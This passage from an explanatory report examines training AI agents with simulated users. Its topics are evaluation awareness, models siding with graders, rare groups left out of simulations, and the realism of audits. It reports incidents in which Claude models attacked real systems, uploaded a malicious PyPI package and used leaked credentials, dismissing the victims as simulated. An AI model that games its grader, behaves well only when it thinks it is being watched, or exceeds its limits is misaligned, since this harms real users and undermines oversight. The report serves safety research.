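This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and colleagues had given the players their blueprints. The researchers therefore knew the players' goals and could learn how people pursue them. The people in the final test were also assigned houses to build. It is uncertain whether such a model would work for people with their own goals, who may be unsure what they want or change their minds.

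Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training conversational assistants in a similar way, with one language model acting as the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the user's hidden task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still have to satisfy the judge. But it would learn to interpret people by practising with a simulated user, which tends to reveal too much too early. If simulated users always mention a budget when they have one, the assistant may learn to assume that a real user who doesn't mention a budget has none.

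### When the simulator leaves people out

An agent trained to raise its average score may neglect people who are rare in the simulation. Suppose an agent can serve customers in either a brisk or a patient style. In this invented example, the brisk style satisfies 40% of one particular group and 80% of all other customers. The patient style satisfies 60% of that group and 79% of the others.

| Group's share of customers | Brisk style, average | Patient style, average | Training picks |
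|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (real customers) | 76.0% | 77.1% | Patient |
| 1% (simulated customers) | 79.6% | 78.8% | Brisk |

However, an agent does not always neglect a rare group. If it can recognise the group's members, it could learn to be patient only with them. The assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to treat just 2% of its users differently. The danger is greater if the simulator leaves out a group, gives its members the wrong reactions, or makes them indistinguishable from everyone else.

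There is good evidence that simulators misrepresent people in these ways. As described earlier, an agent's lower success rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English did not show up in tests with simulated customers. Kirk and colleagues found that their simulated people were much more alike than real people, especially when talking about their emotional wellbeing. Real people raised abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians, while the simulated ones tended to raise safer subjects such as remote work.

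People in distress are hard to simulate, and letting an assistant practice on them is risky. *SimAI* (2026) uses 42 simulated vulnerable users to test how assistants behave in long conversations, and leaves open whether the findings hold for real people. An assistant trained with inaccurate simulations of such users might learn to respond harmfully to the people who most need help.

There is much less evidence that this changes an agent's values. Kirk and colleagues found that an assistant trained on the pooled ratings of a varied population did almost as well as one adapted to each person. This suggests that the problem may often be small, because people's preferences may overlap more than their differences imply. But those ratings came from real people, and a group can fare badly even when the average is good. No one appears to have trained an agent with a group missing from the simulator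 and then checked whether it ignored that group's clearly stated wishes.

### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured more directly what a trained model pursues. They studied its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. A model that wants to satisfy the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader:

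1. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

Putting the same information in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model may recognise that as a test and act accordingly.

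The researchers used two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

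The late version followed the grader in both directions, even when it believed the company's leadership wanted the opposite. Tests of coding style showed a similar trend on average. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users and developers, while its choices between users and developers changed comparatively little. In a separate test, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

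This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more, in the behavioural sense used here, about what its grader rewards. But the experiment had no simulated users, so it doesn't show that an assistant trained with one will still try to please it when talking to a real person. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may think about graders in tasks that resemble its training but try to satisfy the user in ordinary chat.

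The result also makes it seem less likely that an agent would become permanently attached to one simulator's preferences. The late version changed its behaviour almost completely when its beliefs about the grader changed, because it had learned to do whatever it believed the grader rewarded. This could still harm customers. An agent might know the two amounts Mei Davis asked for but not tell her, because it believed it was still being scored by the *MUA-RL* check, which ignores such answers.

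The study by Suh and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test with real people. Their better assistant tended to lose when people wanted a short reply. It could presumably have written one, so this may be a habit that persisted with people who wanted something else. But the assistant could have picked up the habit from the language models that judged its conversations rather than from the simulated user, and the study did not check whether it had enough information to know what each person wanted. The case that agents adopt a simulator's particular tastes therefore still rests mostly on inference. Experiments do directly support the claim that agents learn to pursue approval, though so far only with simulated users and automated graders.

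## What changes when the trained system is more capable than the people being simulated?

Policy B, which pressed customers to confirm early, used a tactic that salespeople have long used, so a developer could find recordings of how people respond to it. A more capable system could act in ways for which no such recordings exist. It may also notice that its user is simulated, and what it learns about people could help it mislead them.

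### Reactions nobody has recorded

A simulator learns from how people react to other people or to existing assistants. If an agent makes an argument that none of those people or assistants has made, the simulator has to extrapolate the reaction from more ordinary conversations.

Suppose an agent finds a new way to talk customers out of refunds. If it works on the simulated customer but wouldn't work on real ones, the agent wastes its practice on a useless trick. It is more dangerous if the trick fails on the simulated customer but would work on real ones, because the developer will then conclude that the agent can't manipulate people. Using a larger model to play the customer might not help, since it can write more fluently without reacting more like a person.

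Some evidence suggests that simulated users react too little when the AI changes. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) cites a study run in parallel with simulated users and real people, in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the people. If this is generally true, simulations will understate the effect of replacing an agent with a more capable one.

Google Research's *ConvApparel* proposes testing simulators on unfamiliar agents by checking whether a simulator that has learned from conversations with helpful assistants reacts plausibly to a frustrating one. Developers can build a frustrating assistant and record how people respond to it, but they can't do this with an assistant more persuasive than any that exists.

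The best reply is that developers can proceed in stages. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, the simulator has to extrapolate only slightly, and developers can update it with people's real reactions to each system before moving to the next.

Results from OpenAI suggest that this can work over small steps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. It used these replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. To test whether the age of the conversations mattered, it compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with its replies in newer ones. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the estimated rates differed by a factor of about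 2.5 at most. Larger errors came mostly from technical differences between the test and ChatGPT. One was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

So old conversations stayed useful for a newer model. But the study measured the model's behavior, not people's reactions, and it warns against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability.

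### What staged use costs, and who bears the risk

The digital bank Nubank already tests its agents in stages. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), it runs batches of 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes, rejects faulty agents, and tests the rest with live customers. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems and keeping the two aligned. Screening keeps the worst agents away from customers, but some customers must still be the first to use the agents that pass.

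Safety also takes many people to establish. If $n$ people use a system and none of them is harmed, the highest rate of harm $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A trial of 300 people in which no one is harmed can rule out only harm rates above about 1%. To show that harm affects fewer than one person in 10,000, a developer needs a trial of about 30,000 people with the same result.

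A small trial can also miss the people most at risk. If 2% of users are easy to manipulate, as in the experiment with gullible simulated users described above, a trial with 100 people has a 13% chance of including none of them. Deliberately recruiting more of them would make the trial more informative, but it would also expose more of the people the system is most likely to hurt.

Persuasion can also corrupt the data. A customer whom the agent has talked out of a refund may still rate the conversation highly, and a simulator retrained on that rating would learn that customers like being treated this way. The developer would have to contact customers weeks later to find out whether they were better off, which would slow each stage.

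### Can a model tell that its user is simulated?

Researchers usually test whether a model can tell tests from real use by showing it a finished conversation and asking which of the two it came from. They report a score called AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

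In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 among nine leading models, and up to 0.95 for conversations in which the AI worked as an agent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and reports scores from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models on a new set of 746 conversations. The two studies used different conversations and questions, so their scores don't show a trend. But the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors, and those developers have since released more capable models.

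Standard tests are particularly easy to spot. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each kind of standard test and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues in its reasoning were mostly obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

Simulated users can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In *TRACER* (2026), people compared a conversation with a real user to one with a simulated user and tried to pick the real one. They succeeded more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but 49.5% of the time when a specially trained simulator did. Models can also detect the difference from a single message. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the user's last message in 998 real conversations. A model judge rated the real message as more typical of a user in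 63.2% of cases and the rewritten one in 11.8%.

An agent in training has no real conversation to compare with the simulated one, which makes the simulation harder to recognize. But it interacts with the same simulator thousands of times, so it may pick up patterns that people miss.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) objects that a model sorting other conversations on request is different from it noticing that it is being tested. This is a fair criticism of the AUROC studies, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the ability. However, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also read GPT-5.2's reasoning without asking it about tests. The model mentioned being tested in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

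In the worst case, an agent would behave badly only with users it believed were real. If it recognised simulated users as well as GPT-5.2 recognised standard tests, a developer would see the bad behaviour in about 1% of simulated conversations, but it would occur in about 95% of conversations with real people. More training with the simulator would hardly help, because training can only penalise behaviour that occurs in the simulated conversations.

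None of these studies found an agent that treats real people differently from simulated ones. Training with simulated users alone never rewards an agent for doing so, so any difference would have to come from elsewhere, such as training that also includes real users and rewards different behaviour with them.

### Making simulated people harder to recognise

Many developers test models with Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the users and surroundings of the model under test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make these tests more convincing. At each turn, the auditor drafts four possible actions. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the most realistic result.

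The table shows how often the tested model judged an audit to be more realistic than a real conversation. If it couldn't tell them apart, the figure would be about 50%.

| Model under test | Ordinary audit | Revised audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The revised audits were still easy to recognise as audits and were further from what they were supposed to test, but they changed the findings. Three of the models behaved worse on average, and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better, largely because the revised audits no longer included the blatant situations in which it had taken drastic action. So a more realistic simulation can make a model look either safer or more dangerous.

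Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code also helps. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports that this raised the share of audits that a model judged more realistic than real sessions from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Replaying real conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did, works better still. On all three of their measures, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The method works because a person wrote every user message, but nobody has answered the model's new reply, so a developer who wants to continue past it needs a simulator again. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues real sessions artificially and measures how much realism this loses.

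Replay can also serve for training, as it did for the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained on recorded conversations.

An agent's suspicion is a problem for a test when it arises only in the simulation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the task itself makes an agent suspicious, it will probably do so in real use too, so the agent's behaviour in the test will still be representative.

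### When a model takes the real world for a simulation

The opposite mistake can also be dangerous. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them run by security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a real company's database. In its reasoning, it described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

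Anthropic had at first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Its later experiments cast doubt on this:

- When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.
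- Just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as often as before.
- When a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, it never used its original route to upload the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

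Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

A model can also decide that the people it meets are part of a simulation. In Anthropic's artificial version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In about a quarter of those harmful runs, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that anyone it met there was a bot or an actor.

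Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. An assistant that practises only with simulated customers would be right, throughout its training, to conclude that the customer isn't real. If it also learned that harming a simulated customer doesn't matter, it might harm a real one whom it mistook for a simulation.

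More realistic simulated users would make it harder for an agent to behave well only when tested. They would not solve this problem, though, because an agent that can't tell simulated users from real ones may suspect that real people are simulated.

The comparison with simulated customers has limits. These were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, the instructions described a simulation, and no user took part in the conversation. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company and assumed attacking it was allowed, so a belief in simulation can't explain every case. Even Mythos 5 may have used the simulation partly as an excuse, since it acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27% compared with 13%).

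Anthropic also found no single cause in training. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, mostly computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused the act as simulated. This became rarer as training went on. Nobody has compared a model trained with simulated people to an otherwise identical one trained without them.

There is better evidence that an agent's beliefs about who it is dealing with can matter. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 language-model agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between members. The agents favoured their own group, but this bias disappeared when the researchers told them everyone in the other group was human. Dividing points is very different from serving a customer, but the result suggests that an agent could treat someone worse if it doubted they were human.

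The most promising remedy is to train the agent to behave well whether or not it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 with more tasks that rewarded accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. So practice in simulations can teach caution, though Anthropic measured the improvement in simulations too.

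### Is an accurate model of people dangerous in itself?

Better simulators would address several of the problems above, but *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that knowledge of people can itself make an advanced AI system more dangerous. The paper uses "human model" to mean anything a system learns about how people think, act or judge, including what they approve of.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is whether people can check the system's work. If an AI system knows only about transport and designs a city network that experts find convincing, the design is probably good. But if the system also knows what convinces experts, the design may only look good. They compare this to an exam, where a high score means less if the student prepared by studying past papers instead of the subject.

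A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let $g$ be the share of the system's designs that are good, and $f$ the share of bad designs that look good. If every good design also looks good, then

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{looks good})=\frac{g}{g+(1-g)f}.$$

With invented values of $g=0.2$ and $f=0.1$, a design that passes inspection is good 71% of the time. If knowledge of the experts raises $f$ to 0.6, this falls to 29%. But the same knowledge might also help the system design what people need, and if it raised $g$ to 0.6, the figure would return to 71%. The argument therefore depends on whether knowing about people improves the work more than it improves the presentation.

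Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system pursuing the wrong goal because of a programming error could do more damage if it understood people, because it could predict their mistakes and the loopholes they would overlook. They write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They add that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might have experiences that matter morally, which would be a reason to worry about running simulated people through millions of practice episodes.

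They themselves set out several objections to avoiding human models:

- It is unclear how to make a system useful without them. A theorem prover needs to know nothing about people, but it doesn't follow that its theorems would improve anyone's life.
- Some knowledge of people leaks in anyway. A transport network is for passengers, and even puzzles contain information about the people who designed them.
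- Written goals usually leave out something people care about. A system that understands people can fill the gaps.

The last of these is the most important for assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues' *Minecraft* assistant, for instance, learned from people's corrections by relying on a model of how they build. Human oversight raises a similar difficulty, because a system that learns from people's corrections also learns about people.

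A false picture of people can do harm too. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles about why people use AI. A copy trained on articles describing users as mostly wanting to exploit others attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In a simulation where agents shared a limited resource, all 15 groups made up of one such agent and four ordinary ones used up the resource. Only one of 15 groups did so when the added agent had instead been trained on articles describing users as wanting to help others.

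That experiment compares different models of people, so it doesn't show that having a model is safer than having none. But it fits Kumar and Garrabrant's conclusion that developers should model people either very well or not at all. For language models, the second option is largely unavailable because they learn about people from the text they train on. Practice with simulated people also teaches them which words get which reactions, and in the experiments with gullible users, that was enough for an assistant to learn manipulation.

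### Using simulated people before a system is known to be safe

Simulators have no data on how people react to superhuman behaviour, so developers should use simulated people to reject systems, not to clear them for release. An agent that manipulates a simulated customer needs fixing, but one that doesn't may still manipulate real people. The first real users should be informed volunteers whom the developer can follow up and compensate, and each new system should be only slightly more capable than the last.

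Because an agent may recognise that its users are simulated, developers should report with every safety result how often it identifies simulated conversations as tests and how often it identifies real ones as tests. If the two rates differ greatly, good behaviour in the simulation is weak evidence of good behaviour with people. Developers should also penalise harm to simulated people as they would penalise harm to real people, even when the agent has correctly worked out that the user isn't real.

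Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is a reason to keep the people who check a system, and any simulations of them, out of its training. If the same simulated customers both train an agent and approve it, the agent has already practised on the customers who judge it. For the same reason, the missing data, recordings of how people respond to superhuman persuasion, is harder to collect safely. These recordings would make simulators more accurate, but an agent trained on them, or with the resulting simulator, could learn how to persuade people.
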